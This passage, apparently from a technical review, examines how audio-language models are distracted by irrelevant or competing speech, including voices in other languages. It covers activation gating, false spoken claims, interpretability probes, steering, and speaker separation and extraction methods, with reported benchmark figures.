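The factor α scales how much one part of the model contributes. At α = 0 that part contributes nothing, and at α = 0.25 it contributes a quarter of its usual strength. If scaling a part restores the answers the model gave without audio, that part is a useful place to intervene. The best place was the 26th of the encoder's 32 layers in Qwen2.5-Omni, the last of 24 in Phi-4-Multimodal, and the 31st of 32 in Voxtral-Mini. Sun and colleagues call these "late audio pathways".

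"Late" here means late in the encoder, before the sound reaches the language model. The language model gets all its information about the audio through the encoder, so it isn't surprising that turning down the encoder's last layers reduces the effect. The experiment offers a convenient way to reduce the effect, but it doesn't show what the language model does with irrelevant speech.

Their remedy, ICAP-Gate, works as follows:

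1. Before the model is put to use, the developers choose a layer and a scale for it, such as 0.25.
2. When a request arrives, a simple rule checks the instruction for words that ask for listening, such as a request to transcribe. It ignores the question itself, so an exam question about sound waves doesn't count.
3. If the instruction asks for listening, the gate stays fully open, with α = 1. Otherwise it applies the chosen scale while the model writes its answer.

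The gate reduced the Answer Flip modestly. With speech playing, the Answer Flip on MMLU fell from 18.9% to 15.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B and from 40.5% to 38.7% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Across all 16 combinations of model, exam and type of sound, the reduction ranged from 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points, and 13 of the 16 reductions were statistically distinguishable from zero. In Sun and colleagues' comparisons, a majority vote over eight answers did at least as well as the gate but took seven to nine times as long as a single answer.

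The more interesting result comes from leaving the gate at 0.25 while asking for a transcript. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's word error rate then rose from 17.7% to 98.6%, so the model could hardly make out a word. Yet at the same setting, unrelated speech still changed 15.6% of its exam answers, more than four-fifths of the original rate. The model may have kept a rough sense of the topic, and the scaling itself may have changed some answers. Even so, it is hard to attribute most of these changes to the model understanding the words. (The transcription test has its own oddities: the 3B version got 61% of words wrong on clear audiobook speech with the gate open.)

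If the rule correctly decides that a request needs no audio, a simpler remedy is to leave the audio out, so that it can't change the model's answer.

The gate doesn't help the model follow the woman in the kitchen. The question "Follow the woman's voice. When is the appointment?" needs the audio, so the gate stays fully open and the model runs as if there were no gate. Closing it partway wouldn't help either, because the gate multiplies the whole signal by one number. At α = 0.25, her voice and the man's would both get weaker, and the balance between them would stay about the same. To favour one voice, a system has to turn some features up and others down, as Griffith and colleagues' network does. Sun and colleagues list recordings with several speakers among the cases they have yet to test.

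### When the speech offers an answer

Audiobook clips almost never contain the answer to an exam question, and Sun and colleagues found none that did when they checked the transcripts for overlap with the questions. The man's phone call is different because "Tuesday at seven" could answer a question about an appointment.

In *One Waveform, Two Stories* (November 2026), Wang, Li and Yoshino tested speech of this second kind against sounds rather than another voice. In one task, a model hears two events in a row, such as a dog barking and then a siren. A synthetic voice then states their order, correctly or incorrectly, and the model has to choose the actual order. Guessing would score 50%.

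With no spoken claim, Step-Audio-2-mini was right 72.6% of the time. A true claim raised its accuracy to 96.8%, and a false one lowered it to 7.5%. The speech starts only after both events have finished, so it can't have masked them.

A score far below 50% means that the model was following the voice. A simple calculation shows how often. Suppose it accepts the claim in a fraction f of trials and otherwise judges from the sounds, with accuracy a. Then

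accuracy with a true claim = f + (1 − f)a

accuracy with a false claim = (1 − f)a

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves f. For Step-Audio-2-mini, f = 96.8% − 7.5% = 89.3%, and a is 70%, close to the 72.6% it scored with no voice. So the voice hardly affected the model's hearing, but in about nine trials out of ten the model didn't use what it had heard. The table applies the same calculation to all five models.

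| Model | No claim | True claim | False claim | Followed the voice (f) | Accuracy otherwise (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 72.6% | 96.8% | 7.5% | 89% | 70% |
| Audio Flamingo Next | 87.4% | 89.6% | 27.6% | 62% | 73% |
| MOSS-Audio 8B | 94.0% | 94.2% | 43.6% | 51% | 88% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.2% | 99.7% | 58.4% | 41% | 99% |
| Spatial-Omni | 92.7% | 86.2% | 70.5% | 16% | 84% |

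For Qwen3-Omni, too, the last column nearly matches the score without a voice. The other three fall short by 6 to 15 points, so the voice may also have made them worse at judging the sounds. (The calculation is rough, because a model may weigh both sources in the same trial.)

Following the voice can be reasonable. A person might also believe someone who describes what just happened, and nobody had told the models that the speaker might be wrong. Much of Qwen3-Omni's problem came from this missing instruction. When Wang and colleagues told the models to answer from the sounds and to treat spoken claims as possibly false, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy with false claims rose from 58.4% to 85.1%.

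Other models gained less or got worse. When asked to name a sound, Step-Audio-2-mini scored about 33% in the presence of false claims, whichever prompt it was given. After the warning, MOSS-Audio repeated false claims about whether a sound was present far less often, but its accuracy didn't improve because it had started answering "no" to most questions. If a model takes fewer answers from the wrong source, that is therefore only weak evidence that it now uses the right one.

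Quiet speech also misled the models. When the voice was 10 dB quieter than the sound they were asked to name, they still gave the voice's false answer in 39% to 66% of trials. Choosing at random among the five options would produce that answer 20% of the time.

Unrelated speech changed only slightly more answers than random noise did, while models adopted a spoken answer to the question in 16% to 89% of trials. The models and tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the effect depends mostly on whether the speech answers the question. That would also explain why source confusion is so common in MUSA, where every distractor contains a plausible answer. It doesn't explain why models adopt the answer even when it is in Spanish or Korean.

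### Concepts that appear in several languages

One possible explanation is that the language of a word matters less and less as the sound passes through the model. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, found evidence for this in Qwen3-Omni using the logit lens. A language model normally uses the activations of its last layer to score every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with the activations of an earlier layer, which roughly shows which words they are closest to.

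Although the recordings and questions were in English, the top word in the middle layers was Chinese 38.5% of the time and English 52.6%. On a music clip, the word for music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian at once. Fan and colleagues checked that the model wasn't simply producing common Chinese words, and found that the Chinese word for music ranked first for 30% of the music clips and 6% of the others.

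In the most striking case, the model's transcript of a clip was garbled and almost empty, but its middle layers pointed to "water", "gate", "scandal" and "Nixon". One clip is weak evidence, but if the pattern holds more widely, a distractor could influence an answer even when the model can't transcribe it.

Two other papers suggest the pattern is common. According to *LASA* (2026), text models group sentences by language in their early layers, by meaning in the middle, and by language again near the output. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) compared speech with text in Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o and found the two most alike in the middle layers. But the two aren't interchangeable, since giving the speech activations at the input the same average and spread as text lowered accuracy on a reasoning test from 62.3% to 46.8%.

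The hypothesis is that when the woman says "Thursday" and the man says "martes", the model represents "martes" as something close to "Tuesday" by its middle layers. It would then have two days of the week that both fit the question. The difference in language could have helped it tell the speakers apart, but would have faded by the time it answers. The model would have to rely on the speakers' voices, which many models use poorly. Some give nearly the same reply whether one person or two people spoke the words.

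Nobody has tested this. Fan and colleagues used English recordings without a competing voice, and they studied mainly one model. The logit lens is also crude. It shows which words an activation resembles, but the model may not use that resemblance. Fan and colleagues did show that the model uses the audio information in these middle layers. They took ten clips that the model answered correctly with the sound and wrongly without it, and copied activations from the run with sound into the run without it. Copying the middle layers restored the right answer in nine of the ten clips, and copying only the last fifth of the layers restored none. However, this method copies everything at those positions, including the voice and the original language, so it doesn't isolate what the languages share.

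### Two other ways a foreign voice could do harm

A second language might instead interfere with the sounds themselves. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (Yanuka, Giryes and Alper, 2026) studied models that transcribe or produce individual speech sounds. These models estimate the language from the whole recording and then force every sound to fit that estimate. In a sentence that mixes French and English, for example, a model may write the English "r" of "right" as a French one. Among sounds that only one of the two languages has, adding the second language made the models miss 32% to 79% of those they had previously got right. They missed far fewer of the sounds that both languages share.

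Yanuka and colleagues also traced the errors to a small set of directions in the activations that carry the language estimate. Shifting a recording's activations from one language towards another along those directions produced the same errors. Similar edits in Whisper changed the language of its transcript, which may be related to Whisper's tendency to translate English remarks into German in MUSCAT. The languages in these recordings alternate, so the results don't show what happens when they overlap.

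A foreign voice could also change the language of the answer without changing its content. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, tested this with text. They put a Hindi sentence in front of English quiz questions, and the sentence told the model to ignore it. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote 58% of its answers in Hindi script, and its score fell by 29 points. But of the 148 answers that had been right before and were now in Hindi script, 120 were still right and were marked wrong because of how the test was scored.

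The other four models hardly ever changed script. Three of them answered "I don't know" much more often, and Qwen2.5 3B did so for 73% of questions, up from 35%. On multiple-choice questions, a single foreign sentence made no significant difference for most models.

These accounts predict different mistakes in the kitchen:

| What the Spanish voice does | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Adds a second meaning that fits the question | "Tuesday at seven" |
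| Makes the model mishear the woman's English | A wrong day or time that neither person said |
| Changes the language of the answer | "Jueves a las nueve" (Thursday at nine) |

Koo's finding that most errors come from the distractor's content favours the explanation in the first row, but it doesn't establish that the competition happens in shared middle layers. A model could keep "martes" as a Spanish word almost to its last layer, pick it by mistake, and translate it only when writing the answer.

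### An experiment that would tell them apart

The first test is behavioural. A bilingual man records matched sentences in Spanish and English, some naming a day for an appointment and others about an unrelated subject. The testers mix each one with the same English sentence from the woman, at the same SNR. If the meaning of the man's speech interferes, Spanish sentences that name a day should cause many more errors than other Spanish sentences, and changing "martes" to "viernes" should change the wrong answers from Tuesday to Friday. If his speech instead obscures the sounds of hers, both kinds of Spanish sentence should cause about the same number of errors.

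In the second part, the testers would play the man's English sentences alone and record how the model's middle-layer activations differ between "Tuesday" and "Friday". They would then add that difference to the activations while the model listens to the woman and the man together, with the man speaking Spanish. If the middle layers represent "martes" and "Tuesday" the same way, the model's wrong answers should change to "Friday", even though the difference came from English. If the answers change only when the man speaks English, the shared-meaning hypothesis is probably wrong. As a control, the testers would add a random vector of the same size.

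Right answers also need checking, because a model can be right for the wrong reason. Testers could use the method in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (Zhang, Li and Du, 2026), which is to mix everyday sounds, ask the model whether one of them is present, and then delete each sound in turn. The model's confidence that the sound it was asked about is present should be higher in every version that still contains that sound than in the version without it.

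In one mixture of a creaking door and footsteps, Qwen3-Omni correctly reported the creak with a score of 3.63, where anything above zero means "present". The score was 2.87 with the creak removed and 0.88 with the footsteps removed, so removing the footsteps lowered the model's confidence in the creak more than removing the creak itself. Across eight models, 6.3% of correct answers failed the check in this way, and the share rose as the competing sounds got louder. With two voices, the testers would remove the woman's and the man's in turn and compare how much each removal changes the model's confidence in "Thursday".

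### Can we steer the model's attention?

If the right words are somewhere inside the model, it may be possible to direct the model towards them. Lin and Lee (2026), in *Steering Where to Listen*, tried this with the timing of sounds in June 2026. They gave a model the same recording with two different instructions, one asking which part contained, say, a cat, and the other asking it to analyse everything. Subtracting the activations for the second from those for the first gave a steering vector, v. They then added a small multiple of v to the activations h in every layer,

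h̃ = h + 0.1v,

and rescaled the result to its original size.

Lin and Lee's 500 test recordings each contain three clips of about five seconds, separated by a second of noise. Some clips are animal sounds and others are speech in English, French, Chinese or Japanese, which means many recordings contain more than one language. To locate a clip, Lin and Lee found the stretch of audio whose share of attention rose most under steering. This stretch covered 60.9% of the correct interval on average in Qwen2-Audio and 68.7% in Audio Flamingo 3. Asking the models for the clip's start time gave 31.8% and 46.8%, and placing the stretch at random gave 27.7%.

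So the models contain information about when each sound or language occurs that is missing from their answers to questions about it. This result covers only locating sounds in time, in clips that never overlap. Lin and Lee didn't test whether steering improves answers about what somebody said. When the woman and the man talk at once, increasing attention to that moment still brings in both voices.

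Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) did use real recordings in which sounds can overlap. In *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding*, they asked models which sound started first, ended last or went on longest. Redistributing a model's attention within the audio corrected more mistakes than increasing its total attention to the audio. Redistributing attention in a single layer raised average accuracy from 55.9% to 59.1%, but doing so in every layer usually made the models worse. They seem to have chosen the best layer using the same questions they used to measure accuracy, so the true gain may be smaller. Their questions are also about timing, and two overlapping sounds can still start at different times.

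The attention heads that Das used to steer models towards one of six speakers may help explain why overlapping speech is harder. Das also chose heads without using audio. He gave text-only models six written passages, found the heads whose activity depended most on which passage the question was about, and used the heads in the same positions in the audio models. These heads steered the description to the chosen speaker in 81% to 95% of trials. The ability to pick out one speaker when people take turns talking therefore seems to come largely from how the models process text.

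Two passages in a written text never occupy the same position, so training on text would not train these heads to choose between two sentences that arrive at once. They may therefore be of little use when the man talks over the woman. This is an inference, because Das's speakers never overlap. Testing a model trained on mixtures, such as MT-LLM, could show whether other heads have learned to choose between overlapping sentences.

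## Does separating the voices or pointing to the speaker solve the problem?

Separating the voices isn't enough on its own, because the system still has to work out which track belongs to the target speaker. Giving the system a cue to the target, such as a short sample of the person's voice, works much better, but only if its developers trained it to use that cue. Most of the evidence comes from speakers using the same language. In the one benchmark made up mainly of mixed-language pairs, extracting the target with a voice sample cut the average word error rate from 38.5% to 14.6%.

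### Two clean tracks and no label

A typical separation program handles the woman's and the man's overlapping sentences in four steps:

1. It turns the recording into a grid, with time along one side and frequency (or features that the program has learned) along the other.
2. For each voice, it predicts a mask, which gives every cell of the grid a number for how much of the sound there belongs to that voice.
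3. It multiplies the grid by each mask. If a cell has a value of 0.8 in one mask and 0.2 in the other, most of its sound goes to the first voice.
4. It turns each masked grid back into a waveform, which gives one track per voice.

The developers train the program on mixtures for which they have the clean recordings, s₁ and s₂. Nothing in a mixture determines which voice should come out first. A common method, permutation invariant training, therefore compares the two outputs, ŝ₁ and ŝ₂, with the clean recordings in both orders and counts only the smaller error:

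loss = min[ e(ŝ₁, s₁) + e(ŝ₂, s₂), e(ŝ₁, s₂) + e(ŝ₂, s₁) ]

Here e measures how far an output is from a clean recording. The program scores equally well whether it puts the woman's voice on the first track or the second, so the order of the tracks doesn't indicate which voice is the target.

So even with perfect separation, a model can make the same error that Koo's models often made with separated tracks. In the kitchen, the phone could transcribe both tracks correctly but take its answer from the man's and tell the woman "Tuesday at seven." A better separator couldn't prevent this, because the voices would already be fully separated.

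A wrong pick can cost more than separation gains. While testing AAD-LLM, Jiang and colleagues measured word error rates on recordings with two competing conversations and background noise. The raw mixture gave 37.4%. Separating it and always taking the right track gave 8.8%, but a blind choice, which was right 50.4% of the time, gave 64.3%. The implied error rate for a wrong track, W, follows from

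64.3 = 0.504 × 8.8 + 0.496 × W,

which gives W ≈ 121%. With these figures, a system has to pick the right track about 74% of the time before separation beats leaving the recording alone.

### Separating speech from everything else

*Focus Then Listen* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that filters a recording according to the user's instruction before passing it to an unmodified audio-language model. The system splits the recording into speech and all other sound. A text model, the router, then determines from the instruction whether the task needs speech, the other sounds or both. For a speech task, the audio-language model receives an equal blend of the speech track and the original recording. For a task about other sounds, the blend is 90% non-speech track and 10% original recording. If the task needs both, the model receives the original recording.

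The blend contains some of the original because separation can damage the sound. The separator that split the sounds slightly more cleanly wasn't the one that gave the best transcripts. (Noise-reduction programs also made results worse in many of the RSA-Bench tests.)

When non-speech sounds were 10 dB louder than the speech, Focus-Then-Listen lowered Audio Flamingo 3's word error rate from 27.5% to 25.4% and Qwen3-Omni's from 20.4% to 18.6%. It helped much more when speech was the interference. Fun-Audio-Chat's score for naming the non-speech sounds rose from 18.3 to 30.3 out of 100 when those sounds were 5 dB louder than the speech.

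The router can also fail. On questions about other sounds, Qwen3-8B always classified the task as needing the whole mixture, so nothing changed. ChatGPT 5.2 routed 48% of those questions correctly.

This method can't remove a competing voice, however well each part works. Call the woman's speech w, the man's m and the kitchen noise n. Even with perfect separation, the model receives

½(w + m) + ½(w + m + n) = w + m + ½n.

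Halving the noise's amplitude improves the ratio of speech to noise by 6 dB. The balance between the woman and the man stays the same, because both are speech. Focus-Then-Listen could instead help when a voice makes false claims about sounds in the recording, since a router that chose "non-speech" would remove most of the voice.

The same calculation shows how far the separator is from perfect. A 6 dB gain would raise a ratio of −10 dB to −4 dB, and Audio Flamingo 3's error rate was only 10.5% at −5 dB without separation. Its actual error rate with the separator was 25.4%, so the separator left much of the noise in, damaged the speech, or both.

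### A sample of the voice

A recording of the target's voice tells the system whom to follow. In Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Cocktail Party*, the model receives three seconds of the target speaking alone, three seconds of silence and then the mixture, all as one piece of audio. It writes a short analysis before the transcript:

1. It states the sex of the person in the sample.
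2. For each voice in the mixture, it gives the sex, the start and end times, and a similarity to the sample from 1 to 5.
3. It names the most similar voice as the target and transcribes only that one.

To make training examples, Zhang and colleagues computed a similarity score s for each clean recording with a speaker-recognition program and converted it to a level:

level = 1 + ⌊5s⌋, for s from 0 up to 1.

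The brackets mean rounding down, so a score of 0.72 becomes level 4 and 0.31 becomes level 2. The levels reduce the model's sensitivity to tiny differences, but they can also hide useful ones. Scores of 0.62 and 0.78 both become level 4, so the written analysis gives no reason to prefer either voice.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on 20,000 examples, chosen from those the model had got wrong. The model writes eight responses to each mixture, and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward for a response is 1 minus its word error rate, plus 1 if it has the required format.

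| System | Two voices | Three voices |
|---|---|---|
| MT-LLM, with a voice sample | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues' model, no written analysis | 7.4% | 17.2% |
| With written analysis | 5.3% | 13.6% |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 4.8% | 12.2% |

These word error rates are for mixtures of English audiobook readers. The model receives the same audio with or without the written analysis, so the improvement from the analysis suggests that part of the difficulty is choosing the speaker.

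The woman could record a voice sample when she sets up her phone, but a traveller can't do that for a pharmacist. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the similar example of a stranger at a party in *Target Speaker Extraction through Comparing Noisy Positive and Negative Audio Enrollments*. Their system instead compares noisy stretches in which the target is speaking with stretches in which the target is silent. The difference between them should be the target's voice, but somebody still has to mark the stretches.

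### A wake word

Many assistants activate on a set phrase, or wake word, and whoever says it is probably the user. *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition* (Mei, Xu and Long, 2026) uses this cue to avoid recording a voice sample in advance. The system receives the wake word as text. At each layer of the speech encoder, an attention step compares the audio with that text, so the encoder can find where somebody says the phrase and follow the same voice afterwards. The language model then outputs the wake word, followed by either the command or a rejection marker.

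The main test has 1,838 Chinese smart-home recordings with appliances, music and other voices in the background, at signal-to-noise ratios from −5 to +5 dB. "Rejected" in the table means the system correctly ignored a command from someone who hadn't said the wake word.

| System | Wrong characters in the user's commands | Other people's commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transcription | 32.2% | 0% |
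| Qwen2.5-Omni, given the wake word as a voice sample | 82.1% | 27.0% |
| Extraction of the target, then transcription | 74.0% | 29.1% |
| Voice comparison, then transcription | 46.3% | 89.7% |
| Mei and colleagues' system | 16.2% | 91.6% |

The comparison favours their system, because they trained none of the others for this task. The second row still shows that explaining a voice sample's purpose in a prompt isn't enough to make a general model use it properly. The third row shows that extraction can also fail badly when the only sample is a short phrase spoken in a noisy room.

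More than half of the system's remaining errors come from rejecting genuine commands from its user. It rejected 9.5% of them, and each rejection counts as missing every character. In the commands it accepted, only 6.9% of characters were wrong.

The user has to supply only the wake word. But anybody else can say it too, including the man in the kitchen.

### A map of who speaks when

Meeting software often runs diarization, which marks when each person is speaking. Polok, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Spoken LLMs in Multi-Speaker Audio via Diarization Conditioning*, feed these marks into a model called Dixtral. For each moment, a diarization program gives the probability that each person is speaking. Let w be the probability for the woman, who is the target, and m the one for the man. Dixtral turns them into four numbers:

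- silence: (1 − w)(1 − m)
- only the target: w(1 − m)
- only somebody else: m(1 − w)
- both at once: wm

If w = 0.9 and m = 0.8, the four proportions are 0.02, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.72. Every layer of the audio encoder has a separate learned adjustment for each of the four cases and blends the adjustments in these proportions. The language model stays frozen, so it keeps its ability to summarise and answer questions.

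The mask can't show which speaker is the target if both are known to be speaking from start to finish, because it then marks every moment as "both at once". Dixtral therefore depends on moments when one person talks alone or on some other difference in timing. These are common in meetings but absent from a mixture with complete overlap.

Polok and colleagues tested Dixtral on English meetings, interviews and artificial mixtures, using an error rate that also counts words assigned to the wrong speaker. Dixtral averaged 15.4%, compared with 44.4% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Errors in the masks can undo much of the benefit. On artificial mixtures of three voices, its error rate was 23.5% with automatic masks and about 4% with perfect ones.

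Better transcripts didn't lead to better answers at first. On questions about what one person said in a meeting, Dixtral scored 54.6% and Gemini 55.1%, even though Gemini had only descriptions such as "the speaker who starts third" to identify the person. After training on similar questions, Dixtral scored 73.0%, higher than the 68.1% Gemini scored with audio from each speaker's own close microphone.

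The diarization is automatic, but it labels people only as separate speakers. Somebody still has to choose which of them to follow.

### Reading the listener's attention

AAD-LLM infers that choice from the listener's brain signals. Jiang and colleagues worked with six epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The patients followed one of two simultaneous conversations, and a small network predicted from their brain signals which of eight broad types of voice they were listening to. A separation program split the audio into two tracks, and the language model received both along with the predicted voice type.

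The system identified the attended speaker 94.4% of the time, and its word error rate for that speaker was 14.7%. But Jiang and colleagues combined the signals of all six patients to cover more of the brain, so the result doesn't show how well the system would work with one person's electrodes. The test also used 50 utterances, which they reused with different versions of the network and with the speakers in both orders. Two voices of the same type would get the same label, so the system couldn't use it to tell them apart.

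In one check, they replaced the ignored speech with speech on a similar topic that could give a different answer to the question, much like Koo's plausible distractors. The score for matching the correct answer fell only from 63.1 to 62.0 out of 100. So pointing to the speaker can prevent source confusion even when the distractor contains a possible answer, at least in this small test without mixed languages.

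The label pointing to the speaker wasn't enough by itself. Even after training, the language model often failed to use it until Jiang and colleagues made the model write the type of each voice, and of the attended one, before answering. Zhang and colleagues' model writes similarity levels first, and Mei and colleagues' model first repeats the wake word. All three methods make the model choose a speaker before it produces any of that speaker's words.

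Few phone users will have implanted electrodes. Jiang and colleagues suggest gaze or head direction as other possible signals, which would be far easier to supply, but they didn't test either.

### Training the assistant itself

The remedies described so far select whose words to use, but an assistant in a group also has to decide whether to speak. In *Cocktail-Talker*, Jiang, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni to begin each turn with one of three markers, for responding, listening silently or ignoring what it heard. The model receives the whole recording up to that point, without separated voices, and optionally the names, sexes and roles of the people present.

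Gemini 3 Pro generated the training conversations, each with three or four speakers including the assistant, and a speech synthesiser voiced them. The team added background sound at several levels to produce 72,000 recordings, totalling about 1,280 hours. After ordinary fine-tuning, the team used reinforcement learning, with a reward of one point for the right marker and one for the right format.

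| Model | Right about whether to speak |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, before training | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 60.0% |
| Cocktail-Talker, fine-tuned | 90.8% |
| Cocktail-Talker, with reinforcement learning | 93.1% |

Qwen3-Omni scored 60.0%, barely above the 57.6% that an assistant would score by never speaking. Most of the gain came from the examples. The three markers added almost nothing, since a version without them scored 90.7%. Cocktail-Talker scored 93.3% in settings that weren't part of training, such as an airport or a zoo.

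Those recordings came from the same pipeline, though, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle real people. The background was never louder than the conversation, and its speakers took turns. Removing names and roles from what people said hurt performance more than noise did, which suggests that the model relies heavily on wording. TPI-Train's hard negatives guard against this reliance. Cocktail-Talker also needs somebody to mark where each turn ends, so it can't yet run live.

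### Does separation carry over to another language?

Separation learned in one language usually works in others, but often less well. *Multi-talker Speech Separation with Utterance-level Permutation Invariant Training* (2017) found that a network trained on English also separated two Danish voices. In *Deep learning based speaker separation and dereverberation can generalize across different languages*, Healy, Johnson and colleagues (2021) tested an English-trained network on a harder case, Mandarin mixtures with echoes in which a man was 5 or 8 dB louder than the woman listeners had to follow. After processing, ten native Mandarin speakers understood an average of 43.5 percentage points more of her speech. An identical network had helped about as much with English.

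Separation can, however, get worse in languages the network wasn't trained on. In *Practical applicability of deep neural networks for overlapping speaker separation* (2019), a network trained on French and Turkish did 3.7 dB worse on Mandarin than one trained on Mandarin, but only 1.2 dB worse on Portuguese. More variety in training seems to help. *GlobalPhone Mix-To-Separate Out of 2* (Borsdorf, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that multilingual training improved separation in languages that weren't in the training data. *SLM-SS* (2026) tested English-trained separators on Chinese mixtures, and its token-based model came close to the best conventional one in word errors.

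A speech model trained on one language can also help extract speech in another. Yıldırım and colleagues improved the extraction of German from English–German mixtures by 1.1 dB with guidance from a model trained on 147 languages. A model trained only on English still improved it by 0.9 dB.

Most of these tests change the language of the whole mixture, so they don't test competing speech in a different language. *Blind Language Separation* (Borsdorf, Scheck and colleagues, 2022) did, using recordings with two speakers of one language and two of another. The network had to produce one track per language. A network trained only on German and Portuguese improved Mandarin–Japanese mixtures by 10.9 dB but made Mandarin–Croatian ones 3.4 dB worse. A larger network trained on 18 other languages improved both, by 14.7 and 9.7 dB. Borsdorf and colleagues found no similarity in speech sounds that explained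 the pattern, and they suspect differences in recording conditions. The tracks come out in no fixed order, so a user would still have to say which language they want.

### A voice sample in mixed-language audio

*Phonology-Aware Speaker Extraction Frontend for Audio LLMs* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether pointing to a speaker helps when the languages differ. Its program, LATTE, uses a short sample of the target speaker's voice to extract that person's speech from the mixture, then passes the cleaned recording to an unmodified Qwen3-Omni. LATTE doesn't require the languages to be specified. It estimates how difficult the mixture is, then runs two, four or six processing blocks.

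The test covers eight languages, including English, Mandarin, Turkish and Zulu, in all 64 combinations of target and distractor, 56 of which pair different languages. The next table gives accuracy on questions, averaged over English, Mandarin and Cantonese.

| Task | Raw mixture | After extraction | Target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a requested detail | 20% | 54% | 68% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 57% | 74% | 88% |
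| Saying who said something | 39% | 67% | 84% |
| Inferring what the speaker intends | 26% | 61% | 77% |
| Recognising emotion | 31% | 61% | 75% |

Extraction recovered well over half of the points lost to the second voice in every row except yes-or-no questions, where it recovered 17 of 31. Chen and colleagues don't describe how they wrote the questions, so the distractors may have been easier to dismiss than Koo's. They also don't explain how the model knew which voice to follow in the raw mixture, so some of the gain may come simply from telling the model who the target was.

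All six extraction programs in the comparison did worse when the languages differed. LATTE improved the target by 15.7 dB in same-language pairs and 14.9 dB in mixed ones, and the other programs' improvement fell by between 1.7 and 2.4 dB. Each language appears equally often as target and as distractor in both groups, so a few difficult languages can't explain the gap. People, by contrast, find a foreign distractor easier to ignore. However, mixed pairs often combine recordings from two collections, which may contribute to the programs' gap.

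The average transcription error rate after extraction is unclear. Chen and colleagues report 14.6%, but their rates for the eight languages average 12.2%. They count errors by character for Mandarin and Cantonese. Both averages are far below the 38.5% for raw mixtures but above the 8.3% for the target alone.

### Choosing between the approaches

The accuracies below come from different recordings and tasks, so they don't rank the systems.

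| Approach | What the user supplies | Main result | Mixed languages tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice sample with written analysis | Three seconds of clean speech | 4.8% word errors, two voices | No |
| Voice sample with extraction (LATTE) | A short recording | 14.6% average error rate | Yes, 56 pairs |
| Wake word | The wake word | 16.2% character errors | No |
| Speaker-activity mask (Dixtral) | A choice of speaker | 15.4% errors, including wrong speakers | No |
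| Brain signals (AAD-LLM) | Implanted electrodes | 14.7% word errors | No |
| Trained assistant (Cocktail-Talker) | Names and roles, if available | 93% right about when to speak | No |
| Language label | The name of a language | Output matches target at 12.0 dB | Yes, English and German |

Delay is harder to compare because the papers mostly measure accuracy on finished recordings. Healy and colleagues' network needs to hear what comes after each moment of sound before processing it, so its output can't be immediate. Zhang and colleagues' model has to write its analysis before it starts the transcript. Dixtral repeats the work for each speaker a user wants to follow. LATTE needs the least computation of the extraction programs in its comparison, but Chen and colleagues leave its delay in real use to future work.

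For the privacy of the man in the kitchen, whether a system separates or extracts voices matters more than how accurate it is. Separation produces a clean track of his phone call. AAD-LLM keeps both speakers' tracks and can answer questions about the ignored speaker, and Dixtral can follow anyone in the recording. A program that extracts only the woman's voice passes on much less of his, though the microphone still records him. Extraction that relies on a stored sample of her voice reduces her own privacy, because the sample can identify her. Using a wake word instead avoids storing a sample.

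If she is willing to store a voice sample, extraction is the best-supported method for her situation, where she speaks English and he speaks Spanish. The traveller at the pharmacy counter has no sample of the pharmacist's voice, and a language label would also select the other customer, who is speaking Spanish too. Xu and colleagues' method might work there if the traveller could tap the screen whenever the pharmacist was speaking.
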